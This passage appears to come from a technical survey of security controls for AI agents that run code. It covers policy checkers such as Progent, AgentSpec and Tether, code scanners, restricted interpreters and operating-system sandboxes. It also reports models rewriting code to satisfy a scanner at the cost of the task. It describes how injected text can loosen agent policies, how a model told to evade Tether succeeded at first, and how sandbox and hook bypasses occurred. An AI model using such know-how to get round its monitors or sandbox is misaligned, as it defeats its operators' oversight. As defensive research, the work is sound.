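Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, which is a list of rules that each allow or forbid one tool under conditions on its arguments. A rule for the sales job might allow `send_email` only when the recipient is the sales team's address. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent receives an explanation of the refusal and can then try something else.

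A language model drafts a policy, or set of rules, for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. If the task later needs more access, for example because an emailed list of jobs includes posting to a chat channel, the model can propose a replacement policy. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, then checks whether the current policy already allows every call that the new one would. The new policy takes effect immediately if it passes this check and needs approval if it fails. Even if an injected instruction misleads the model, it cannot widen the agent's access without that approval.

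On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of agent attacks, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these runs Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore measure the quality of the drafted rules more than the protection the solver gives. With the first draft of the rules and no updates, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. With human review, none did, but this assumes a security-minded reviewer who would reject any malicious address.

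In the same study, attacks aimed at the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly. There is little other evidence. Toyoda and colleagues count one published test of a policy monitor against an adaptive attacker. That test used a single attack template on Progent, and the defence held.

Shi and colleagues measured the burden on the user, who would have to approve 6% of policy updates, but not the running time. Checking a rule should be quick, but Progent also uses a language model to check after each tool call whether the policy might need an update, and this probably takes much longer.

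AgentSpec, the rule language by Wang and colleagues, offers more ways to respond. Each rule has a trigger, such as an attempt to run Python code, one or more conditions to check, and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, run a different action or have the model reconsider. The two-state rule might look like this:

```
rule @no_network_after_secret
trigger PythonREPL
check secret_read_earlier
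      opens_connection
enforce stop
end
```

The conditions are Python functions that a person or a model has to write. Sistla and colleagues class AgentSpec as stateless, meaning it judges each action without considering earlier ones. This seems too harsh, because the functions can receive a record of the run so far. But the record contains the agent's code and its output, not the files the code opened, so `secret_read_earlier` could miss a script that hides the name of the file it reads.

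Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 risky coding instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In 58 of the other 89, the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91%. They did worst on programs that leak information through side channels such as timing, flagging 3 of 25.

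Wang and colleagues also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. The coding tests included no ordinary tasks, so they do not show how often the rules would interrupt normal work. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds and checking its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds, a small overhead in runs that averaged 25.4 seconds. Responses that wait for a user or a model take longer.

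Shi and colleagues argue that tool calls are the natural place for a check because an agent affects the outside world only through them. But as the theft of the credentials file showed, the text of a shell command doesn't always reveal what the command does.

### Rules that follow the data

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in November 2026, bases its rules on what a command did. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds outgoing requests at a proxy. It infers a sequence of actions from the system calls, using 11 general types that include reading, copying and uploading a file. Tether forwards a request only if the policy allows every action up to that point, and it applies the file changes to the real machine only if the policy allows every action in the sequence.

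Each file has a label that records how confidential it is, from Public to Secret, and whether its contents come from a trusted source. A copy takes on the label of the original. Sistla and colleagues give an example with three commands:

1. The agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub. The report is public, so Tether allows the upload.
2. The agent copies a confidential inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, and the report now has the inventory's label.
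3. The agent repeats the upload command from step 1 exactly. Tether refuses it.

A single rule, which allows uploads only of public files, produces all three decisions. It still works if the agent passes the inventory through a chain of temporary files, because every copy keeps the label. Dogwood keeps a log of events instead of labels. Sistla and colleagues report that it needs separate rules for a single copy, a chain of two and a chain of three, and that by default these rules cover at most the previous 24 hours.

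Tether verifies the policy itself. Sistla and colleagues built the policy language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven statements about their test policy, which has 24 rules and many exceptions. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context, whatever sequence of allowed actions it takes, provided the agent starts without any.

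The proofs concern the general actions, so they hold on a real machine only if Tether infers those actions correctly. An early version missed hard links, which give one file a second name. A model told to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of its attempts at first, and in none by the third version.

For the main test, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of server administration and software engineering. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews the agent's actions:

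| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

When given the written policy, the reviewing model interrupted harmless work less often but missed more attacks, because it applied the list of permitted sites inconsistently. Neither version of Auto Mode caught attacks hidden inside scripts.

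Tether's perfect score covers only runs whose actions it can model. Sistla and colleagues excluded background processes and database operations, which Tether can block but not analyse. They also excluded harm within the rules, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent may change. Because they refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks, it would probably block more harmless runs on an unfamiliar workload. They give no figure for overhead, but report that strace, the tool that records system calls, slowed their experiments and that a faster tool could replace it.

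### Who writes the rules

A policy needs knowledge from several people. A company's administrator knows which data must stay inside the company, a developer knows which tools are dangerous, and the user knows the current task. In Progent, each of them can add a layer of rules, and a lower layer decides only what the layers above it leave open. On the laptop, the company could forbid all access to the credentials file, and the rules for the task could allow the one spreadsheet.

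Few users will write a policy for every request, so a model has to draft most of the task-specific rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from descriptions of the risks and a tenth of the test cases. On the remaining cases, these rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. When asked to protect critical configuration files, o1 sometimes listed only the files in its examples, which left similar ones exposed. To stop a household robot from causing damage by pouring liquids, it banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Newer models would presumably do better.

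*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies another weakness in *Progent*'s drafting method. Hostile text in a tool's result can lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver detects such a change, but the outcome then depends on whoever approves it. The paper warns that hand-written policies are also prone to error, and that Progent's guarantees are only as good as the policy.

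A person can check a model's draft more easily by reviewing what the rules should achieve than by reading every rule. For the Tether policy, that means reviewing seven security statements instead of 24 rules with their exceptions, although someone still has to choose the right seven. Sistla and colleagues had a model propose the policy, ran each version on recorded tasks to find faults, and confirmed that the seven statements still held. They compare the task with the security community's effort to write practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, which took about five years.

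### Signs of a bad policy

People soon notice a policy that is too tight, because tasks fail and the log fills with refusals. The 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked are typical. In 50 of them, the agent tried to edit a protected system file not mentioned in the task, for instance while installing software. In seven, it contacted a site not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues regard these refusals as correct and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead.

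The other 17 came from reading files with sensitive labels. A command such as `grep -r`, which searches every file under a folder, opens those files along with the rest. Tether then treats the agent as having read the secrets and blocks its later steps. System calls show that a program read a file but not whether it used the contents, so a better-written rule would not solve this.

A policy that is too permissive produces no errors, even during an attack, so the administrator has to look for excess permissions. The administrator can compare the permissions with the log and remove any that the job never uses, or plant a fake credentials file and try to read it from inside the job. With a formal policy, a program can also search for a sequence of allowed actions that ends in a forbidden result, as Tether does when it cannot prove a statement.

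People complain only about rules that are too tight, so repeated repairs tend to loosen a policy. Each repair should therefore grant only the access the job needs. If a spreadsheet library can't write its cache, for example, the administrator should give it access to the temporary folder, not the whole home directory.

Detailed conditions also reduce both kinds of error. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools without checking their arguments. With that defence, the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks and more attacks succeeded, because the email tool that sends the summary to the sales team can also send the customer list to a stranger.

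## Checking code in its own language: scanners and restricted interpreters

The policies described so far limit which files, programs and connections a process can use. Other controls work inside the programming language. A scanner examines code before it runs, and a restricted interpreter runs code without some of the language's usual functions. Both can identify the line the agent needs to change, whereas the kernel normally returns only a permission error.

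### How a scanner finds a flaw

Most scanners use static analysis, which examines source code without running it. This is mainly a defence against security flaws in code that otherwise works, like the one in the sales team's lookup page. That flaw takes three lines of Python:

```
region = request.args["region"]
query = "SELECT * FROM sales WHERE region = '" + region + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line takes what the visitor typed, the second pastes it into a database query, and the third runs the query.

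A pattern rule describes what suspicious code looks like. The simplest rules are regular expressions, which search the text for sequences of characters. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, matches the code's syntax instead, so spacing doesn't matter. A simple rule might flag any call to `execute` with pieces of text joined inside its brackets. It would miss the flaw above, because the joining happens one line earlier, and it would wrongly flag a harmless query that joins two fixed pieces of text.

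Data-flow analysis follows the visitor's text through the program. The tool has a list of sources, where outside data enters, and a list of sinks, where that data can do harm. Here it would trace the text from `request.args` through `region` and `query` to `execute`, and raise an alert. It would not raise an alert for a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database never treats it as a command.

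CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, traces data across functions in this way, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues explain in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026). They also note that fixed lists of sources and sinks cause both false alarms and missed flaws, because the lists do not account for what a particular application does.

### CodeShield

Meta built CodeShield to scan code that models write. It is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of controls for agents. LlamaFirewall's other main parts check for prompt injection and for signs that an agent has abandoned the user's goal. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta uses the set in production.

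CodeShield uses Semgrep rules and regular expressions. According to Meta's *CodeShield* documentation, it covers eight programming languages and more than 50 categories of weakness, and it scans in two stages. The first scan takes less than 100 milliseconds and settles about 90% of inputs. If it finds something suspicious, a more thorough scan follows, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average, a delay that is hardly noticeable in an agent's work.

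Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives an example much like that of the sales page, in which a coding agent copies a database query with the same flaw from a popular post. The post contains no hidden instruction, so the prompt filter has nothing to detect. CodeShield rejects the code, the agent rewrites it, and CodeShield scans each new version until one passes.

### How many flaws get through

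Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, tested the accuracy of the detector behind CodeShield, which then had about 189 rules. They labelled 50 model-written snippets per language by hand and found that 96% of the snippets the detector flagged were insecure (its precision) and that it flagged 79% of the insecure snippets (its recall).

Other scanners did much worse in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026). Reviewers checked 1,080 samples that GPT-4o had written for tasks designed to provoke particular weaknesses, and found the expected weakness in 39% of them. Semgrep had a precision of 52% and a recall of 54%, and CodeQL had a precision of 67% and a recall of 34%.

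Suppose a model writes 1,000 snippets and the same 39% are insecure. For CodeShield, the arithmetic is:

1. Insecure snippets: 1,000 × 0.39 = 390.
2. Caught: 390 × 0.79 ≈ 308, which leaves 82 missed.
3. All flagged snippets: 308 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 321.
4. Wrongly flagged: 321 − 308 = 13 of the 610 secure snippets, or about 2%.

A better model might write insecure code only 10% of the time. If each scanner still misses the same share of insecure snippets and wrongly flags the same share of secure ones, the results change as follows:

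| Scanner | Missed, of 390 insecure | Wrongly flagged, of 610 secure | Missed, of 100 insecure | Wrongly flagged, of 900 secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeShield | 82 | 13 | 21 | 19 |
| Semgrep | 179 | 194 | 46 | 287 |
| CodeQL | 257 | 65 | 66 | 96 |

As models improve, a larger share of the alerts will therefore be false. With 100 insecure snippets, Semgrep would raise 341 alerts, about five in six of them false. Combining scanners helps only a little. Based on Firouzi and Ghafari's figures, a system that blocked any snippet flagged by Semgrep or CodeQL would still miss 164 of the 390 insecure snippets and wrongly block 223 secure ones. Some of these false alarms may be real flaws, because the reviewers checked each snippet for only one weakness.

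CodeShield probably leads the table largely because of how it was tested. Bhatt and colleagues used their own detector to find flawed open-source code, then asked models to write similar code, so the models were likely to produce flaws that the detector's rules already covered.

The choice of tasks can greatly change a scanner's recall, the share of insecure programs it flags. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit, a Python scanner, on working programs from three models and judged the programs' security separately. The scanners flagged between 80% and 94% of the insecure programs on RiskyPy, a benchmark whose makers chose tasks that set off these scanners, but between 4% and 6% on SecEvalPlus, which covers many weaknesses with no recognisable pattern.

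The high recall on RiskyPy was not very useful either, because the scanners also flagged most of the secure programs. Between 48% and 61% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 46% to 58% of all working programs. BaxBench tested whether real attacks on web applications succeeded. They succeeded on 38.6% of the DeepSeek-V4.1-flash applications that Semgrep or Bandit flagged, compared with 41.0% of all the model's working applications, so an alert did not indicate a higher risk.

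These errors also affect studies that measure the security of model-written code by counting alerts. For example, *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) relied on CodeShield, CodeQL and Snyk Code to assess C and C++ programs from ten models.

### When the agent rewrites code to satisfy the scanner

Meta's example assumes that code is safe once it passes the scanner. To test this kind of feedback, Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each line a model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert to the prompt, and had the model continue from there.

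With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and set off neither scanner rose from 10.0% to 57.1%. The share that worked and were actually secure rose much less, from 52.5% to 64.4%. When the model criticised and revised its own code without a scanner, this second share reached 63.5%, although the model used about ten times as many output tokens. No method in the study made the two older Qwen models significantly better at writing secure, working code.

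A scanner can also flag a setting that the task requires. The BaxBench applications had to accept connections from outside their container, but one Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first, and the applications became unreachable. A harness that sends alerts back to the agent should therefore rerun the application's tests after every repair, and someone should switch off rules that contradict the specification.

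### Why no scanner can decide every case

Better rules would reduce these errors but could never eliminate them. No algorithm can determine, for every possible script, whether it ever opens the credentials file. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which applies to any question about a program's behaviour unless the answer is the same for all programs.

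Suppose a scanner could always correctly determine whether a script will open a particular file. For any calculation P, we could write a script that runs P and then opens the file. The script would open the file only if P finishes, so the scanner would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every calculation, so the perfect scanner cannot exist.

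Many individual scripts are still easy to judge. Rice's theorem means only that a scanner must misjudge some scripts or give no answer for them. An execution-time check on the file avoids this problem because it refuses the request if the script makes one, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

Code that builds other code while it runs is particularly hard to scan. In Python, the function `exec` runs a piece of text as a program. If the script downloads or decodes that text during the run, a scanner that checks the script before the run finds the call to `exec` but not the dangerous instructions. A rule can flag every call to `exec`, but some legitimate libraries use it too.

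A script can also steal data without containing any suspicious code. The version of `summarise.py` that uploads the credentials file reads files and sends data with the same functions as thousands of legitimate programs. Bhatt and colleagues designed their rules to find insecure coding practices, and this script may not contain any. Whether the upload is theft depends on what the user asked for, which is not recorded in the code.

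### Cut-down interpreters for agents

A developer can block most of the actions available to a script instead of trying to predict its behavior. Several recent agents run model-written Python in a reduced form of the language. *SpatialClaw* (2026) describes a spatial reasoning agent that turns each piece of code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its instructions, and rejects code that uses file access, network access, or `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code. A second check uses regular expressions to find methods that write files, such as `.to_csv`. The agent receives the error and can correct its code within the same step.

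The code-running agent in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), which answers questions about medicines, uses a stricter language. It leaves out `while` loops, class definitions and global variables, partly because these make code harder to analyse. Scripts may call only a short list of built-in functions, and a timer stops any script that runs too long. If the code breaks a rule, the agent falls back on an ordinary search of its sources. *STELP* (2026) also rewrites code that passes its checks into a safer version before the interpreter runs it.

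This approach suits calculations better than general programming. `summarise.py` would fail under most of these restrictions because its spreadsheet library needs ordinary Python with access to files. The script would need only arithmetic if the harness opened `q3.xlsx`, passed the rows to the script as a list of numbers and text, and saved whatever the script returned.

### Why the guard is easy to reach

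A cut-down interpreter usually runs in the same process as the script it restricts, so the two share memory and objects. This makes it hard to meet Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof. In Python, an object carries references to its class and to other parts of the running program. Any object the harness passes to the script might therefore lead back to functions the harness meant to remove.

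*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* acknowledges that an attacker could try to follow such references into the host process, so its sandbox gives the script a proxy that intercepts access to the real object. But a proxy has to cover every way of reaching the object, including any that new versions of the language add.

Two vulnerabilities show how easily developers overlook one:

- **CVE-2025-5120** was a sandbox escape in the local Python interpreter of smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents. The interpreter did not sufficiently restrict what code could do through permitted modules and functions. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0.
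- **CVE-2026-22709** was a sandbox escape in vm2, a JavaScript library that places proxies between untrusted code and its host. The library failed to filter some of the functions that pass between them. The fix came in version 3.10.2.

Moving the script to a separate process removes the shared objects. *ExecuGraph* (2026) describes a system that does this for code it generates and tests. The new process has a five-second limit and a reduced set of built-in functions. It inherits no environment variables, so it does not receive the access key in the parent's environment. If the script gets around the restriction on built-in functions, the operating system will still let it read the user's files unless another control prevents this.

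*EffGen* (2026) lists the ways its filtered interpreter can still be attacked and recommends running the interpreter inside a Docker container in production. The container limits what a script can reach if it escapes the interpreter, so the filter doesn't have to be perfect.

### Python's audit hooks

Python's audit hooks, proposed in *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) and added in Python 3.8, look like a ready-made firewall. Before a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, connecting to a network address or importing a module, the interpreter raises a named event and passes the details to every registered hook. A hook can record the event, block the operation by raising an error, or end the process.

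On the laptop, a hook could refuse any attempt to open the credentials file through Python's normal functions. Hooks can also inspect the finished text of code that a script builds while it runs, which a scanner could not find in advance. The interpreter triggers the hook with a `compile` event when it turns that text into a program.

But the specification states that audit hooks are not a sandbox. Dower reports that every past attempt to build one inside CPython, the standard version of Python, had failed. The basic difficulty is that Python itself needs the functions a sandbox would have to remove. For example, removing the function that compiles text into code would stop Python from importing modules from source code, but if it remains for Python's own use, hostile code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

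Some people built sandboxes with audit hooks anyway. The Python developer vstinner (2021) described a hacking competition that had done so and led to several reports to Python's security team. The developers later added a warning to the documentation through the change *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*. Malicious code can easily disable or bypass a hook added from Python. Security hooks must at least be written in C and installed before the interpreter starts, and the administrator should remove modules that let code change arbitrary memory.

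Hooks are more useful for keeping records. Dower gives the example of a network monitor that can report that a program is listening on port 5678, but not the program state that led to it. A hook runs inside the program, so it can record that state. When no hooks are active, the extra checks change Python's speed by at most about 5% in either direction.

### Permissions in Deno and Node.js

Deno and Node.js, which both run JavaScript outside a web browser, can restrict a whole process. Deno refuses access to files, the network, environment variables and other programs unless the user grants it. If the model had written the spreadsheet job in TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, the harness could start it like this:

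```
deno run --no-prompt --allow-read=sales/q3.xlsx \
  --allow-write=sales/out summarise.ts
```

The script could read the spreadsheet and write its summary, but Deno would block access to the credentials file. The permissions apply to all the code in the process, so a library has the same access as the script that loads it. They do not apply to other programs, so if the user also allows the script to start a shell, the shell has the user's full access to the laptop. Deno's developers advise people who run untrusted code to also restrict it with the operating system or a virtual machine.

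Node.js has the opposite default. A script has full access unless the user starts it with the `--permission` option, in which case it needs separate permission to access files, run other programs and, since version 25, use the network. Its developers compare the system to a seat belt that guards against mistakes in trusted code, and they promise no protection against malicious code.

Node.js's permission checks are part of a large runtime that has to interpret file paths correctly. CVE-2025-55130, a flaw in how Node.js handled paths involving symbolic links (files that point to other locations), let a script reach files outside its permitted folders. The developers fixed it in security releases in January 2026.

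### The rise and removal of Java's Security Manager

More ambitiously, Java's developers tried to give different permissions to different pieces of code in the same process. In the 1990s, web browsers downloaded and ran small Java programs, called applets, from websites. The Security Manager, part of Java from version 1.0, placed no restrictions on code already on the machine but denied applets access to files and the network. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) explains that this was practical because Java had only eight core packages, whose code could call the Security Manager to check permissions before each sensitive operation.

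Java 1.2 applied the principle of least privilege to all code. Nothing had access by default, and users granted permissions to particular programs and libraries. When code tried to open a file, the Security Manager checked the permissions of every piece of code in the chain of calls that led to the request. This prevented an untrusted program from opening the file through a trusted library.

The same rule complicated ordinary tasks. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of a program that gets the local time. Java has to read a time-zone file to find it, but the program may not have permission to read files. The time library therefore had to assert its own permission in place of the program's. By 2024, more than 1,000 methods in Java checked permissions and more than 1,200 raised their own privileges in this way. Java's maintainers had to review every change to these methods.

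Few people benefited from this work. OpenJDK gives several reasons:

- **Permissions were brittle.** A developer could not restrict only one resource. To limit which files a program read, the developer also had to list every other permission the program needed.
- **Libraries were hard to write.** An application often needed all the permissions of the libraries it used, so many developers simply granted everything.
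- **Checks were slow.** The Security Manager was therefore off by default for programs started from the command line.
- **The threats had changed.** Browsers no longer ran applets, and the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses identified in 2020.

With Java 17 in 2021, OpenJDK marked the Security Manager for removal, and hardly anyone objected. Java 24 disabled it permanently in 2025, which allowed the maintainers to delete more than 50,000 lines of code, including tests. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a later version will remove the remaining programming interface. Mullan and Buckley recommend restricting Java programs from outside, with containers, virtual machines or operating system controls.

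Some of these reasons are weaker for AI-driven code. A company that lets agents run scripts influenced by strangers' web pages again faces the threat that disappeared with applets, and a model could draft the long permission lists that developers refused to write. But the maintenance problem would remain. With permission checks in more than 1,000 places, one missing check can let code escape, and every new language feature may need its own check.

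### WebAssembly

WebAssembly avoids many of these checks because code starts with no access to the host system. It is a compact instruction format, and developers can compile programs written in C, Rust and other languages to it. A compiled program, called a module, has its own block of memory, and the runtime prevents it from reading or writing anywhere else. The module cannot make system calls and can affect things outside its memory only by calling functions that the host program provided when the module started.

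Suppose the harness runs the spreadsheet job as a module. Through WASI, a standard set of such functions for files and other system resources, the harness gives the module read access to the `sales` folder and write access to `sales/out`. The module can open files by name only within those folders. It has no function for opening the credentials file elsewhere in the home directory, so nobody has to remember to block that file. Engineers call this capability-based security because code can access a resource only if it holds a handle to it.

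The boundary depends partly on the runtime. In 2023, the developers of the widely used runtime Wasmtime fixed a compiler bug (CVE-2023-26489) that allowed modules on common desktop and server processors to reach memory outside their block. Still, the boundary the runtime must enforce is much smaller than Python's whole object system.

The more common mistake may be giving the module too much access. Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, lets Python and JavaScript code share objects, which is convenient in a browser but risky on a server. The workflow tool n8n used Pyodide to run users' Python code, and a sandbox bypass (CVE-2025-68668) let people who could edit workflows run commands on the host machine. Version 2.0.0 fixed the flaw, and n8n offered a separate Python runner to replace the Pyodide one.

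WebAssembly also limits which code an agent can use. Python libraries that contain compiled parts need a WebAssembly version, and programs that start other programs or open ordinary network connections often need changes. WebAssembly works well for calculations and small plug-ins, but these limits make it a poor choice for an agent that has to install packages and run a project's tests.

### When to use these controls

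An outer boundary is essential for hostile code. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) requires strong isolation for any agent that runs code it has written. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta evaluation that also recommends CodeShield, makes sandboxing the first priority for models with a code interpreter. Scanners and language restrictions can then work inside that boundary.

A scanner is most valuable for code that people will keep. The sales page may serve customers for years, and fixing its database query before release takes less work than relying on RASP to stop an attack later. A false alarm makes the agent try again, which is usually acceptable if tests catch broken repairs. A scan adds little for a script that runs once and is then discarded, such as `summarise.py`, because an outsider will never have a chance to exploit a flaw in it.

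Language restrictions are worth having when the job is narrow or the restrictions can be set in a single line. A Deno script with access to two paths is safer than one with full access, even if a determined attacker might escape. A restricted interpreter also stops many accidents early and returns an error that the agent can act on. For code from unknown sources, WebAssembly is the strongest of these options, provided that the host gives the module only narrow functions, such as one that reads a single spreadsheet. A function that runs any command the module supplies would let the module do everything the host can.

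## Enforcing the rules in the operating system

The operating system's controls sit on the other side of the system call, so a script that escapes from a restricted interpreter still has to get past them. Linux and macOS offer several such controls:

| Control | What it can inspect | Who may install it | Child processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp (Linux) | The system call's number and its arguments, as plain numbers | Any process, on itself | Inherit the filter |
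| Landlock (Linux) | The file or folder, the TCP port, and some signals and local sockets | Any process, on itself | Inherit the rules |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | File paths, network use and other operations | Any user, when starting a command | Inherit the profile |
| Namespaces (Linux) | Nothing; they remove things from the process's view | Any user, unless the system forbids it | Stay inside |
| eBPF (Linux) | Whatever data the chosen hook provides | Normally only an administrator | Not automatic; the eBPF program has to track them |

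### Seccomp filters

Seccomp lets a process give the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs on each system call the process makes. The filter can allow the call, make it fail with an error or end the process. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says the purpose is to expose less of the kernel, since most programs never use many of the available calls and any call may reach a kernel bug.

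The filter receives each argument only as a number. For `socket`, which creates an endpoint for communication, the numbers give the type of network, so a filter can refuse all internet sockets. For `openat`, which opens a file, the argument for the file's name is a pointer, the address in the script's memory where the name begins. A filter can refuse every attempt to open a file for writing, but it cannot distinguish `q3.xlsx` from the credentials file because it cannot follow pointers. The Linux kernel documentation says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

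An ordinary process can install a seccomp filter once it has set a flag that permanently prevents it and its descendants from gaining privileges. It can add more filters later but cannot remove any. The Linux feature io_uring lets a program place file and network operations in a queue it shares with the kernel, which performs them without a separate system call for each. Seccomp doesn't check those operations, so a sandbox that relies on it should block the system call that sets up the queue.

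### Landlock rules

Landlock can allow access to some files and block others, which seccomp cannot do. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes it as a way for any process, even one without special privileges, to restrict its own access. The process lists the kinds of action to restrict, adds rules for the exceptions, and applies the set to itself. On the office laptop, a small launcher could restrict all file access, make exceptions for `q3.xlsx`, the `sales/out` folder and Python's own files, and then start Python. The script and any program it started would inherit the rules. According to Salaün, Landlock rules can only add to the restrictions that other controls impose, so a hostile script can't regain access by adding its own rules.

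Files that were open before the launcher applied the rules stay usable. The launcher should therefore close everything the script doesn't need.

What Landlock can restrict also depends on the age of the kernel. A change to the Linux kernel in April 2026 added control over named UNIX sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without it, a script with no network access might still use a local service to fetch a page or open a file. The Linux kernel documentation recommends a best-effort approach in which a program uses whatever restrictions the kernel supports. This is sensible for a photo viewer but risky for an agent, whose user may not know that some restrictions are missing. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* describes this behaviour in OpenAI's Codex, which keeps Landlock as a fallback. On kernels too old for Landlock, the fallback lets the agent run with less isolation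 instead of refusing to start.

### Seatbelt profiles

On macOS, the command `sandbox-exec` starts a program under a Seatbelt profile, a list of rules that the kernel applies to the program and everything it launches. The central rules for the spreadsheet job might look like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read*  (literal "/Users/ana/sales/q3.xlsx"))
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/sales/out"))
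```

A working profile would also have to allow Python and the system files it loads. The second line already refuses all network access.

Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why the makers of the coding tool Cursor chose Seatbelt to sandbox agents on the Mac. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, which could have let programs written by the agent inherit the trust users place in Cursor. Containers would have run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, so coding agents on the Mac rely on an interface that Apple advises developers not to use. However, removing it would break a lot of important software, including Chrome.

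### Namespaces

A namespace gives a process its own version of some part of the system, such as the folders, the network connections or the list of running processes. A script in a new network namespace has no route to the internet. A script in a mount namespace that contains only the `sales` folder and Python cannot open the credentials file, because the file has no path in that namespace.

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that sets up namespaces and starts a command inside them. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows the beginning of the command that Codex builds: `bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind $CWD $CWD`. The first part makes the whole disk visible but read-only, and the second makes the current folder writable. So every installed tool keeps working, but the credentials file is also readable unless another rule hides it.

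Ordinary users can create these namespaces only if the system lets them act as administrator within their own isolated view. That gives them access to kernel code normally reserved for administrators, and Ubuntu has restricted this permission since version 24.04. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to make an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests installing the standard bubblewrap package, but also gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's exception is safer than that command because it leaves the restriction in place for all other software.

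### eBPF hooks

An eBPF program is a small program that the kernel checks for safety and then runs whenever a chosen event occurs. It adds little delay, and an administrator can replace it without restarting the machine. Seccomp filters use an older and much more limited form of the same technology.

An eBPF program can refuse an action before it happens if it is attached to a hook in Linux Security Modules, the kernel's framework for access control. If it is attached to a tracepoint, a place in the kernel meant for observation, it can record a system call or have the process killed, but it cannot make the call fail. Which actions the program catches depends on which hooks its developers use, as ActPlane's missed UDP message showed.

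Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator rights, because it runs inside the kernel and can observe other users' processes. This makes eBPF better suited to a company that manages its machines than to a coding agent that a developer installs. An administrator can also attach an eBPF program to a machine where agents are already running, whereas a launcher has to apply seccomp and Landlock before the script starts.

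### Three rules as system calls

Only some rules keep their full meaning when translated into system calls. The first two rules below come from the spreadsheet policy. The third would apply to a later version of the job that converts foreign sales using exchange rates from a central bank's website.

| Rule | Main system calls | What the kernel can enforce | What it cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
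| Read `q3.xlsx` but not the credentials file | `openat`, then `read` or `mmap` | Landlock and Seatbelt can allow one file and refuse the other | That the script uses the figures only for the summary |
| Start no program except Python | `execve` | Landlock and Seatbelt can limit which program files may run | What Python does once it starts |
| Contact only the central bank's website | `socket`, `connect`, `sendto` | Landlock can allow connections to port 443 only | Which website answers |

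The first rule has to control opening a file as well as reading it, because a program with a handle to the file can access its contents in several ways. It can read them piece by piece, map them into memory, or use `sendfile` to copy them straight into a network connection.

For the second rule, a seccomp filter cannot block every `execve` call, because the launcher needs one to start Python. It also cannot allow only Python, because `execve` receives the program's name as a pointer, which the filter cannot follow. Landlock can limit execution to the interpreter's own files. This stops the script from starting a shell, but the script can still delete any file it has permission to delete.

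The third rule loses the most precision when the operating system enforces it. An example in the Linux kernel documentation allows "HTTPS connections" by allowing port 443, but nearly every website uses that port. The kernel can't check the website's name either, because the script has already looked up a numeric address by the time it calls `connect`. Coding agents therefore often enforce this kind of rule in two stages. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system blocks every network connection except a local socket that leads to a proxy, and the proxy checks the website's name. A rule that forbids all network use needs no proxy, because the kernel can enforce it exactly.

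### The gap between check and use

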